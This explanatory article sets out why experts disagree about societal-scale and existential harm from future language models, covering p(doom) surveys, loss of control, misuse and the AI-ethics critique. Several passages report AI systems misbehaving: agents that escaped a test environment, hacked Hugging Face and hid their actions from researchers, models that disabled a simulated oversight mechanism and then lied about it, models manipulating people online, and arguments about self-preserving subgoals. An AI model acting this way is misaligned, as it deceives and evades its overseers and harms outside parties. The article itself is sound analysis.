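# Expert disagreement about societal-scale harm from future language models

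## What the experts disagree about

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) broadly agree that today's chatbots help people commit fraud and spread falsehoods. They disagree about whether later, more capable models could harm whole societies, and whether that harm would differ in kind from the harm chatbots do now. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, informally called p(doom), vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares two well-known computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

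The experts disagree partly about what models that nobody has built yet will do, and partly because they often mean different things by "catastrophe" or "societal" harm.

### From language models to agents

A large language model is a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to continue a passage. It computes which fragment of text is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Nobody writes the rules for doing this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the model is a network of simple processing units, whose output depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. Whenever the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. In a second stage, developers reward outputs that people prefer or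 that a program can verify, such as a correct answer in mathematics, and penalise the others. This lets developers steer the model's behaviour, but they cannot fully predict or control it.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) points out that language models produce fluent text more easily than factual text because they are trained to predict patterns, and that users often take a confident tone as a sign of reliability.

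A chatbot is a language model that people use through a conversation window, usually with filters and web access. Over a billion people now use such programs every week. An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a browser, a memory and the controls of a computer, with code that lets it plan a step, carry it out and use the result to continue. A chatbot can write a holiday itinerary, and an agent can also book the tickets. A person usually decides whether to act on what a chatbot writes, but an agent may act without anyone stepping in. Agents can also handle increasingly long tasks. By the end of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, they could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of such tasks doubles every four to seven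 months.

### Near-term, societal-scale and existential

Near-term harm is harm that current systems already cause or plainly could, such as fraud, misinformation, bias and loss of privacy. In a "distress" scam, for example, a criminal uses cloning software to copy a grandchild's voice, then phones a relative, pretends to be the grandchild in trouble and begs for money. Victims reported losing over $5 million to distress scams in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The cloning software may not be a language model, but a language model can write the caller's script.

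Societal-scale harm affects a whole society or humanity, through either a single event or slow accumulation. A 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI made the phrase familiar. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) contrasts it with harm to individuals, but includes harms to individuals when they are widespread enough. Its concrete example is the "flash crash" of 2010, which involved no language model. Share-trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People then intervened and reversed the damage.

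Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they threaten (one person, a local group, or all of humanity) and by whether the victims could recover ("endurable" or "terminal"). An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom argues that an all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have qualified, while a smaller exchange between India and Pakistan would not, though it would be terrible for the cities it struck. His AI example is a machine far more intelligent than people that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

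In Bostrom's usage, whether something is an existential risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because nobody could be sure then. The definition of an existential catastrophe is also unsettled. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions, including the loss of humanity's potential and the loss of expected value in its future. Two people who give different probabilities of existential catastrophe may therefore be estimating different events.

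The three terms also overlap. "Near-term" describes when a harm happens, while "societal-scale" and "existential" describe its size and permanence, so a harm can be both near-term and societal-scale. For example, misinformation that chatbots spread today would be both if it damaged a whole country's public life.

### Five senses of "different in kind"

Experts who ask whether harm from future models would be different in kind could mean at least five things: how many people are harmed, whether anyone can undo the harm, whether a person or the system causes it, whether there is a record of past cases to learn from, and whether existing laws and institutions can deal with it. A harm may be new in one of these respects and ordinary in the others. Comparing the cloned-voice scam with a loss of control over AI systems is a good way to test these distinctions.

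Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. They say the systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity, for instance with access to cloud computers or permission to move money. Some experts think the result could be as bad as human extinction. Others consider it implausible, either because they expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

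The first difference is the number of people harmed. A distress-call scam harms one household. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with total losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion reported across all complaints. The true share is probably higher, since the FBI believes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved. A severe loss of control could affect everyone alive. But numbers alone show only a difference of degree. Enough scams would add up to societal-scale harm on Critch and Russell's definition, so anyone who argues from numbers that there is a new kind of harm has to say how many victims it takes.

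Widespread harm can sometimes be undone. The flash crash struck a whole market, and people reversed it. Fraud is often partly reversible. The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers, and in the 3,900 incidents of all kinds that it took up in 2025, it froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. (The bureau gives no separate figure for voice scams.) A victim who never gets the money back may be ruined for life, but society recovers. Loss of control is hard to reverse by definition, because if engineers can simply switch off a misbehaving system, they have not lost control of it. The definition covers cases where recovery is "extremely costly" as well as cases where it is impossible. An extremely costly recovery may take years and then succeed, so only the impossible cases could be terminal in Bostrom's sense.

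In the scam, a criminal uses a tool to get money, and harm follows if the tool works as intended. The usual account of loss of control starts from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a small example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a computer game, always with the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had given the agent a slightly different goal from the one the researchers had in mind. A person could also cause loss of control deliberately, by instructing a system to escape it.

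Some harms fit neither description. No single trader or program caused the flash crash, and Critch and Russell put such cases in a separate category, where responsibility is spread so widely that nobody in particular is accountable. One source for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) goes further, arguing that in large networks of organisations that use AI, the cause can be virtually impossible to find and there may be no single cause. For this reason, *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published lists of AI risks, classifies the cause of a risk separately from the area of life where the harm occurs.

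Annual complaints to the FBI's centre rose from 49,711 in 2001 to just over a million in 2025, and investigators can use them to see which frauds are growing, whom they hit and how the money moves. The record on AI is much thinner. The bureau's comparison for victims aged 60 and over has no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, because it did not yet capture that category. There are no past cases of a loss of control on the scale that worries some experts. Bostrom makes this lack of precedent central to existential risk in general, since people cannot learn by trial and error when the first error is final. There may be smaller incidents to study, however, just as impacts by small meteors help scientists estimate the danger from large ones. In one laboratory experiment that Bengio and colleagues report, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight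 mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Experts disagree about whether such experiments help in estimating the danger of a large-scale loss of control or merely show what a model does when researchers push it.

The last sense concerns laws and institutions. Fraud was a crime long before voice cloning, and police forces and banks have routines for dealing with it. In 2025 the FBI worked with Indian police on 13 joint operations against fraudulent call centres, which led to about 175 arrests. These arrangements fail many victims, but governments can expand them. For loss of control, the United Nations panel finds that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and it calls the institutions for independent risk assessment embryonic. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn developers' voluntary safety practices into legal duties. The gap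 extends beyond loss of control. A passage in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* observes that some harms to society are hard to express as a violation of any one person's rights. This leaves it unclear who could bring a complaint. Unlike the other four senses, this one can change by decision, and a harm that no law covers today may be routine work for a regulator in ten years.

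### Who counts as an expert

No licence or professional body defines an expert on the future of AI. Studies draw on several groups, and each knows something different.

Researchers who publish at the large AI conferences are the easiest experts to find, because their names are on the papers, and the biggest surveys rely on them. They understand how people build and test models, but that knowledge alone is not enough to predict how a bank, an electorate or a labour market will respond. Staff at AI laboratories can see systems that outsiders cannot, including ones companies use only internally, but their employers make money from the technology. Safety specialists study misalignment and related problems full time. Many presumably chose the work because they were already worried, so their concern is a poor measure of what the wider field believes.

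Social scientists, including economists, lawyers and political scientists, study the institutions that would have to absorb any harm. The economist Daron Acemoglu was a senior adviser to the safety report by Bengio and colleagues. That report also includes forecasts of AI capabilities made with the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasters are a separate group who may know little about AI in particular, and the reason to listen to them is their record. Superforecasters, for example, have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions about world events. It is much harder to test whether that skill carries over to events that are decades away or without precedent.

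The averages in Field's survey depend partly on who answered. Field mostly invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, some 20 professional contacts and participants in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety. About two-thirds of those who answered were academics, a sixth worked in industry and fewer than a tenth were safety researchers. If safety researchers had outnumbered academics by as much, the averages could have been quite different even if each group held the same opinions.

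### Reading a survey

The median is the middle answer when the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The response rate is the share of invited people who reply. Field wrote to 1,090 people and 111 replied, a rate of 10%. When the rate is low, the results may have non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. A low rate doesn't show that this bias exists or which way it would skew the results.

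A median estimate can hide a split between two groups of experts. Suppose eleven researchers each give a p(doom): five say 1%, one says 5% and five say 50%. The median is 5%, but only one researcher gave that answer. A headline reporting it would suggest that researchers are mildly worried, when they are really divided into two camps. The mean is about 24%, which nobody gave as an answer. If the five most worried researchers raised their estimates from 50% to 90%, the mean would rise to about 42%, but the median would stay at 5%.

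Field found a similar pattern. Respondents rated the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people across most mental work, but Field defined it more strictly as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The mean answer was 2.98, almost exactly neutral. Yet 42% of respondents agreed with the statement, and academics averaged 3.18, while safety researchers averaged 1.86. There were at most ten safety researchers, too few to measure the size of that gap precisely.

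## The view that future models bring a new kind of danger

Some researchers, including people who build the most capable models, think that a later model could do harm from which society never recovers. They argue that progress is fast, that models increasingly act on their own, that training gives nobody a way to check what a model is aiming at, and that a capable model could also serve one malicious person. They also argue that a large enough failure would be permanent, so people could not learn from it as they have learned from fraud. Few of them give all these reasons equal weight.

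### Progress that surprises the people making it

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard way of training chatbots on human preferences, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) sets out one of the most explicit versions of the argument that future models bring a new kind of danger. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to do all of AI research within 18 months. Christiano estimates several months to several years. Once AI can do this, each improvement in training would produce more and better automated researchers, which would find further improvements.

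This loop could slow down because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and because experiments need computing power, which is scarce. Christiano thinks the loop might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, algorithms could improve more in six months than they have in the nearly ten years since the appearance of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion and its expected result superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything.

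Christiano describes the existing evidence for the loop as very uncertain. Other insiders mainly report surprise. Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist with a decade in AI, describes being repeatedly surprised despite constantly revising predictions. Matthew Rahtz, also at Google, has spent three years measuring what models can do and calls the recent pace a shock. Both comments accompany *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and the lead author of the *International AI Safety Report*, was similarly surprised earlier. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he recalls realising, when ChatGPT came out, that the field was much further along than he and many others had assumed.

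Forecasters who keep erring in one direction have reason to adjust. But their surprise supports only the claim that progress is fast, and is weak evidence about whether automated research would speed up further research. Informed people still disagree about that. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) includes a debate about the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put it at around 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo above 50%.

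### Agents that act without a person

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Worried researchers often cite this attack. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, discusses it in an interview summarised in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). The agents had been told to work out how to exploit a software flaw, but they also worked out how to cooperate and hid what they had done from the researchers. In September OpenAI disclosed more hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards.

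Benton (2026) adds in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Anthropic's models have manipulated people on the internet. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, said in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Ajeya Cotra* that the attack might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get".

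These agents hacked a real company during a test. An attack on one company falls far short of loss of control in the strict sense, but sceptics can no longer say, as they could before 2026, that models misbehave only in laboratory scenarios staged by researchers.

### Aims that nobody can check

Developers can observe and reward a model's behaviour, but they cannot directly observe its goals. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026, Bengio traces the problem to both stages of training. The model first learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals, and it picks up those goals with the patterns it reproduces. People later rate its behaviour, and they can be wrong. Raters often score flattery above the truth, and they cannot penalise a scheme they do not detect. An honest model and one that conceals its mistakes may therefore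 earn the same reward, in which case training will not favour the honest one. The agent that went to the coin's old location was a harmless example of this problem. Its behaviour looked right until the researchers moved the coin.

Bengio adds that some subgoals help with almost any goal. A system that keeps running and gains control over its surroundings is more likely to finish its task, whatever that is, so it may act to protect itself even though nobody gave it that aim. When Bengio writes that a system "seeks" something, he means that it behaves as if it were pursuing what training rewarded, and he makes no claim about consciousness.

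Hinton gives the example of an AI that people ask to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one, he says, would understand that people wanted this in order to live in a better world. Hinton therefore accepts that some crude misunderstandings will fade as models improve. But he still worries that a system much smarter than us would often take control, because that is how to get things done.

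One objection is that nobody can test this argument before it is too late. Ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against someone who put the chance of one in that period at 10%, because that person already thought there was a 90% chance of avoiding it. Bengio responds by looking at the mechanism. If his hypotheses are right, misbehaviour could keep getting more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train them. Evidence against him would be more capable models behaving steadily better under the same kind of training.

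This answers part of the objection. Counting incidents would be a poor test, because companies now run more agents and look harder for trouble. Researchers would have to compare older and newer models on the same tasks. Even a clear trend would not settle whether it ends in a permanent loss of control. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how relevant it is that present AIs mostly seem pretty nice. On Bengio's account this is weak evidence, because a model rewarded for approval during training will seem nice whatever else it aims at. A sceptic can fairly answer that a theory is hard to refute if it discounts good behaviour but treats all bad behaviour as evidence.

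### One malicious person

People could cause a disaster with a future model even if it has no hidden aims. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio names three global threats: catastrophic misuse (for example, by terrorists), the concentration of power, and loss of control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists the misuses researchers fear most, such as biological weapons, devastating cyberattacks and the crippling of essential infrastructure. Hinton also warns of misuse, using the example of Vladimir Putin, who could give an AI a nefarious goal.

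A model that faithfully did what its user wanted would make a terrorist's work easier. Solving misalignment would therefore not remove this danger unless developers could also control whom a model obeys. Such misuse has the same cause as voice-cloning fraud, a user with harmful intent. But a fraudster has to target households one at a time, whereas a terrorist could harm many people at once, and the damage might be impossible to repair.

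Christiano worries more that an adversary could steal AI labs' methods and race ahead if the labs slowed down for safety. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. Christiano therefore wants the labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take months, possibly up to a year. He admits that few people share this view.

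### A failure that nobody can undo

People have made many technologies safer by letting them fail and then correcting the fault. This works for fraud because the police, the banks and nearly all their customers can still study each scam after it happens. Learning from a failure requires survivors who still have the power to change things. Extinction would leave no such people, and neither would a permanent loss of control, even if billions lived through it.

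Christiano expects that people who build superintelligence without more robust alignment will permanently lose control of it, and that most people could then die. His argument does not require everyone to die. He told Patel in November that "it would be hard for humanity to recover" (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026).

If trial and error is no use against such a failure, developers have to get safety right beforehand. Bengio therefore asks them to demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to release. A bank that loses 4% of its money to fraud each year can improve its defences after each loss. But if the risk of an irreversible failure were 4% every year, the chance of one within ten years would be about one in three (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%).

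The calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, but that risk might well fall if people learn from smaller accidents. The argument from irreversibility therefore depends on the argument from speed. If models improve gradually, society may have many incidents like the Hugging Face attack to learn from before a fatal one. An intelligence explosion lasting six months would leave little time to learn. Irreversibility also makes a failure more serious but gives no reason to think one is likely, so a critic who finds the earlier steps implausible can accept it without becoming more worried.

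### From the pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

These ideas reached a wide public in 2023 through two documents. The first was an open letter of 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It has 31,810 signatures. The laboratories did not pause. The letter mixes several fears, so someone worried only about propaganda could have signed it. It asks whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, and risk losing control of our civilisation. Its references include both *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on large language models, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

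The second document is one sentence long. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those who declared on 30 May that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was kept short because, according to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might help. It does not say how extinction would come about, when, or how likely it is. Some researchers who study present harms regard such warnings as a distraction.

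The 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 all worked for leading AI companies. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research and that there is "a real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace this work deliberately.

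The statement's 1,171 signatories asked only that society have the option of slowing down to gain time, and did not call for an immediate slowdown. They gave no probability of catastrophe, so the statement does not show that they all think one is likely.

The signatories also had different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and writes that we must slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed to help establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Laura Weidinger of Google wants assurances that the technology will serve the public interest, and Edward Hughes of Inherent wants time to understand how society is changing. Christian Ryan of Anthropic mentions the liberties of the free world. Only 76 signatories left comments, so the reasons of the other thousand or so are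 unknown.

### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Axios counted more than 110 million views of his post within the week. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, distinguishes Coxon's claims from readers' interpretations of them. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under, but not fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He also thinks that private companies should not make this decision alone.

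Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Christiano published his statement the next day. Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said the chance of extinction was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high". He said this in one of a series of videos described in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post.

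The numbers look alike, but they cover different events and periods.

| Who | Main steps in the argument | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September | No plan for the aims of a superintelligence | AI kills all humans | Above 10% within ten years |
| Christiano, September | Speed, unintended aims, permanence | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 4% in one year, 15% in three |
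| Christiano, November | The same, with theft of models | AI takeover | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" in one year |
| Nanda, September | None reported | Human extinction | At least 10%, no period reported |
| Hinton, September | Subgoals, bad actors | Human extinction | 10% is reasonable |
| Coxon, September | AI that improves itself | AI could "kill us all" by 2030 | None |
| Benton, September | Speed, divergent aims, competition | Humanity may not survive | None |
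| Bengio, September | Misuse, concentrated power, unintended aims | Catastrophe of several kinds | None |

Christiano's September figures imply that he expected the danger to grow. A steady 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years, so his 15% requires roughly 6% in each of the second and third years. The rise from September to November is harder to measure because "more like 10% than 1%" is a loose phrase, and 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in terms of ratios. He also said that the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view of that case as a 50% chance of disaster. Christiano warns that his September numbers express a subjective belief, not the output of a model that gives precise or stable estimates. Axios explains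 that people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas the public hears it as a safety alarm.

Many people took the warning as advertising. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a value that Axios put at up to $2 trillion, and these skeptics reasoned that calling a product dangerous enough to end the world also makes it sound powerful. Employees replied at once, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collects their posts. Coxon had already written that this was not a marketing stunt and that executives tone down their fears for the press. Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would give up all his shares in the company for a one-percentage-point better chance of survival. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI declined to give a probability of extinction, which would be odd if he were using fear as marketing.

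Such replies make it likely that these people are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Bengio gave the Security Council a better answer when he said that many independent experts had validated the agents' dangerous behaviour, so nobody has to take the companies' word for it. Many people outside the companies are also concerned. In October, he and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). However, people who are independent of the laboratories can still have interests of their own. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build safer AI, received more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany.

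Self-interest can also lead people to play down danger. Bengio admits that he minimised his colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to continue the work he loved. Some of those who take the danger most seriously are the companies' harshest critics. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how much competition constrains them. He told Reuters that "if you're doing a very dangerous thing", you should just slow down.

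Experts who agree about the danger still disagree about what to do. Coxon left the industry, Hinger stayed at Anthropic, and Christiano joined OpenAI's board because he thinks the company could reduce the risk significantly. Bengio has urged staff who put safety first to leave. CBS News quoted his latest warning, from 24 November, in the title *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Four days earlier, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reported that Hinton, when asked whether AI could exterminate mankind, saw "a significant chance of that". He added that people could still do a lot to prevent it but were not putting nearly enough effort into finding out how.

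## The view that present harms deserve the attention

Many researchers in AI ethics, who study how automated systems affect the people subject to them, think that warnings of extinction focus on the wrong danger. They argue that present harms have identifiable victims, and that a court or regulator could hold the companies involved responsible. They also regard these harms as already societal, because they occur through welfare offices, employers and search engines that nearly everyone depends on. In their view, talk of future machine minds lets companies shift the blame onto their products.

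The best-known of these critics also doubt that language models are becoming minds. Someone who doesn't share that doubt can still agree with them about who is being hurt now.

### "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post that said "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook's software had translated into Hebrew as "attack them". The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors use the case in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) to show how a fluent mistranslation can hurt someone. People understand a text by imagining what its writer meant, but Bender and her co-authors argue that a language model means nothing by its text. It strings words together according to how they tend to combine, and the reader supplies the meaning. They call such a model a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by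 chance). Its text can enter a conversation without any person being accountable for it.

Bender and colleagues also asked who is harmed by ever larger models. An earlier team had estimated that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. The Maldives may be largely under water by 2100, yet nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there. Web text also over-represents young people and people in rich countries, and English web text over-represents racist and sexist opinions, which models repeat and can amplify. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

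The paper already contains an argument about distraction that is unrelated to extinction. It argues that researchers who spend their time making large models do well on language tests have less time for methods that deal with meaning, or for languages with little data.

### Who answers for a machine

The pause letter of March 2023 cited the Stochastic Parrots paper. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They named three harms that were already happening: companies exploit workers and take data without permission, synthetic media spreads around the world, and a few people gain more and more power. They argued that the people who build these systems should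 be held accountable, rather than the systems themselves.

They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists and the workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

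The reply's claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was a little unfair, since the letter included questions about propaganda and jobs. However, the letter proposed nothing to help the workers.

Bender still makes the argument about responsibility in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an encyclopedia article, using the example of Diella, an Albanian government chatbot. In September 2025 the prime minister announced that Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. A program can choose a contractor if the task is purely mechanical, but Bender thinks it far more likely that the task takes judgement, in which case the elected politicians are avoiding a duty.

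Bender draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum to explain why it is hard to hold anyone responsible when a computer system causes harm. So many people build, buy and run the system that each can point to another, sellers use software licences to disclaim liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and the computer itself is easy to blame. Sometimes the blame falls on the person closest to the failure instead. The safety driver in a self-driving car, for example, may take the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as a crumple zone takes the force of a crash.

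Bender and Hanna (2026) raise the same concern in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, a podcast episode about a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held on AI and extinction. One panellist, David Krueger, said people would lose control of autonomous agents, not chatbots. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the research institute Gebru founded, answered that this ignores the officials and managers who decide which critical systems to connect an agent to. Maréchal, a policy researcher, pointed out that nobody who discusses nuclear weapons imagines that the bombs make the decisions.

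In the same episode, Bender described agents as text generators connected to other software, with "random actions" as the result. That description fits badly with the coordinated attack on Hugging Face two months later, because the actions of OpenAI's agents were not random, whether or not the agents understood anything. Hanna's point fits the attack better, since OpenAI built the agents, set their task and ran the test. "The agents broke out" describes the same event as "OpenAI failed to contain its agents," but it leaves out the company, which, unlike the agents, could pay damages.

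Many people who fear a loss of control also use the second sentence. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI by name, and Bender admits that Krueger seemed to put some of the responsibility on the companies. Companies can still cite misalignment as an excuse, because it concerns aims that developers did not intend, but the excuse is weak if they knew about the danger and went ahead.

Bender's article also summarises a 2024 paper in which Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal of building AGI to a group of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that people who hold these ideologies treat present suffering as unimportant compared with the interests of vast numbers of simulated people in the far future. Their argument may explain why some donors and researchers chose the subject, but it cannot show that those people's predictions are wrong. It also applies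 poorly to Hubinger's estimate, which covers only the next ten years, because most of the people at risk in that period are already alive.

### Harm through ordinary institutions

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in its child welfare system. Bender cites research on the data that officials feed into such programs. The data include a family's use of public mental health services but not private ones. They therefore record a poorer parent's treatment but not that of a parent with the same problem who can pay for a private therapist. This can affect every family the agency screens, even if no one there is prejudiced.

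Work is another such institution. Companies pay people, usually very little, to label data, rate a model's answers and sometimes steer a supposedly driverless car from another country. Bender cites an estimate that this kind of data work accounts for about 80% of the effort in a machine-learning product. Translators have lost commissions and been offered work correcting machine translations instead, which pays less without being proportionately easier. In Hendrix's interview *Taking on the AI Con* (2025), Hanna predicted that AI would make people's jobs worse without taking them, and Bender called the right to organise an important kind of AI regulation.

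These harms are societal on Critch and Russell's definition if they are widespread enough, but they are not existential in Bostrom's sense. Several of the examples involve software that is older and narrower than a language model. Bender groups them together because companies sell them all as "AI", a term that in her view has never referred to one coherent set of technologies. But if she is right about the term, the record of a screening tool is weak evidence of what a language model will do.

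### A list of language-model risks from 2021

The most influential early list of risks from language models alone appeared in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), whose 23 authors all worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It sorted 21 risks into six areas and marked each as "observed" if it had already occurred or "anticipated" if it needed further study.

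They listed three risks under misinformation, which they defined as false information spread without intent to mislead. A model can spread false beliefs, cause material harm through bad medical or legal advice, and lead users to do something unethical or illegal. They classified all three risks as observed. They expected larger models to keep making such errors, even if developers trained them only on true sentences. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat". They also noted that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it.

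Under malicious use, the paper listed four risks, all anticipated rather than observed: cheaper disinformation, fraud and targeted manipulation, code for cyberattacks or weapons, and illegitimate surveillance and censorship. According to the paper, a model would hardly lower the cost of sending a scam email, which was already tiny, but it could continue the conversation after a victim replied, which scammers then usually had a person do. Complaints to the FBI about AI-assisted fraud show how quickly an anticipated harm can become an actual one.

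Weidinger and colleagues' list of risks leaves out those that depended on capabilities several years away, including superintelligence. It also leaves out harms from training, such as the working conditions of data workers, and risks from systems that combine language with images or robotics. The list therefore omits part of what Gebru and colleagues put first in 2023, as well as what Hinton and Bengio fear most. It has no entry for an agent that attacks an outside company without orders. Weidinger and colleagues called it a snapshot that would need updating, and *The AI risk repository* later used it as the starting framework for a larger classification.

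In 2026, Laura Weidinger and Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, were among those calling for more caution about future models, and they did so without giving up their concern about misinformation.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

After the extinction statement of May 2023, the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The 2024 article *Big bang, low bar* discusses their editorial and notes that the question of extinction had by then reached the White House and Downing Street. The editors and other critics were making a causal claim, although they rarely spelled it out.

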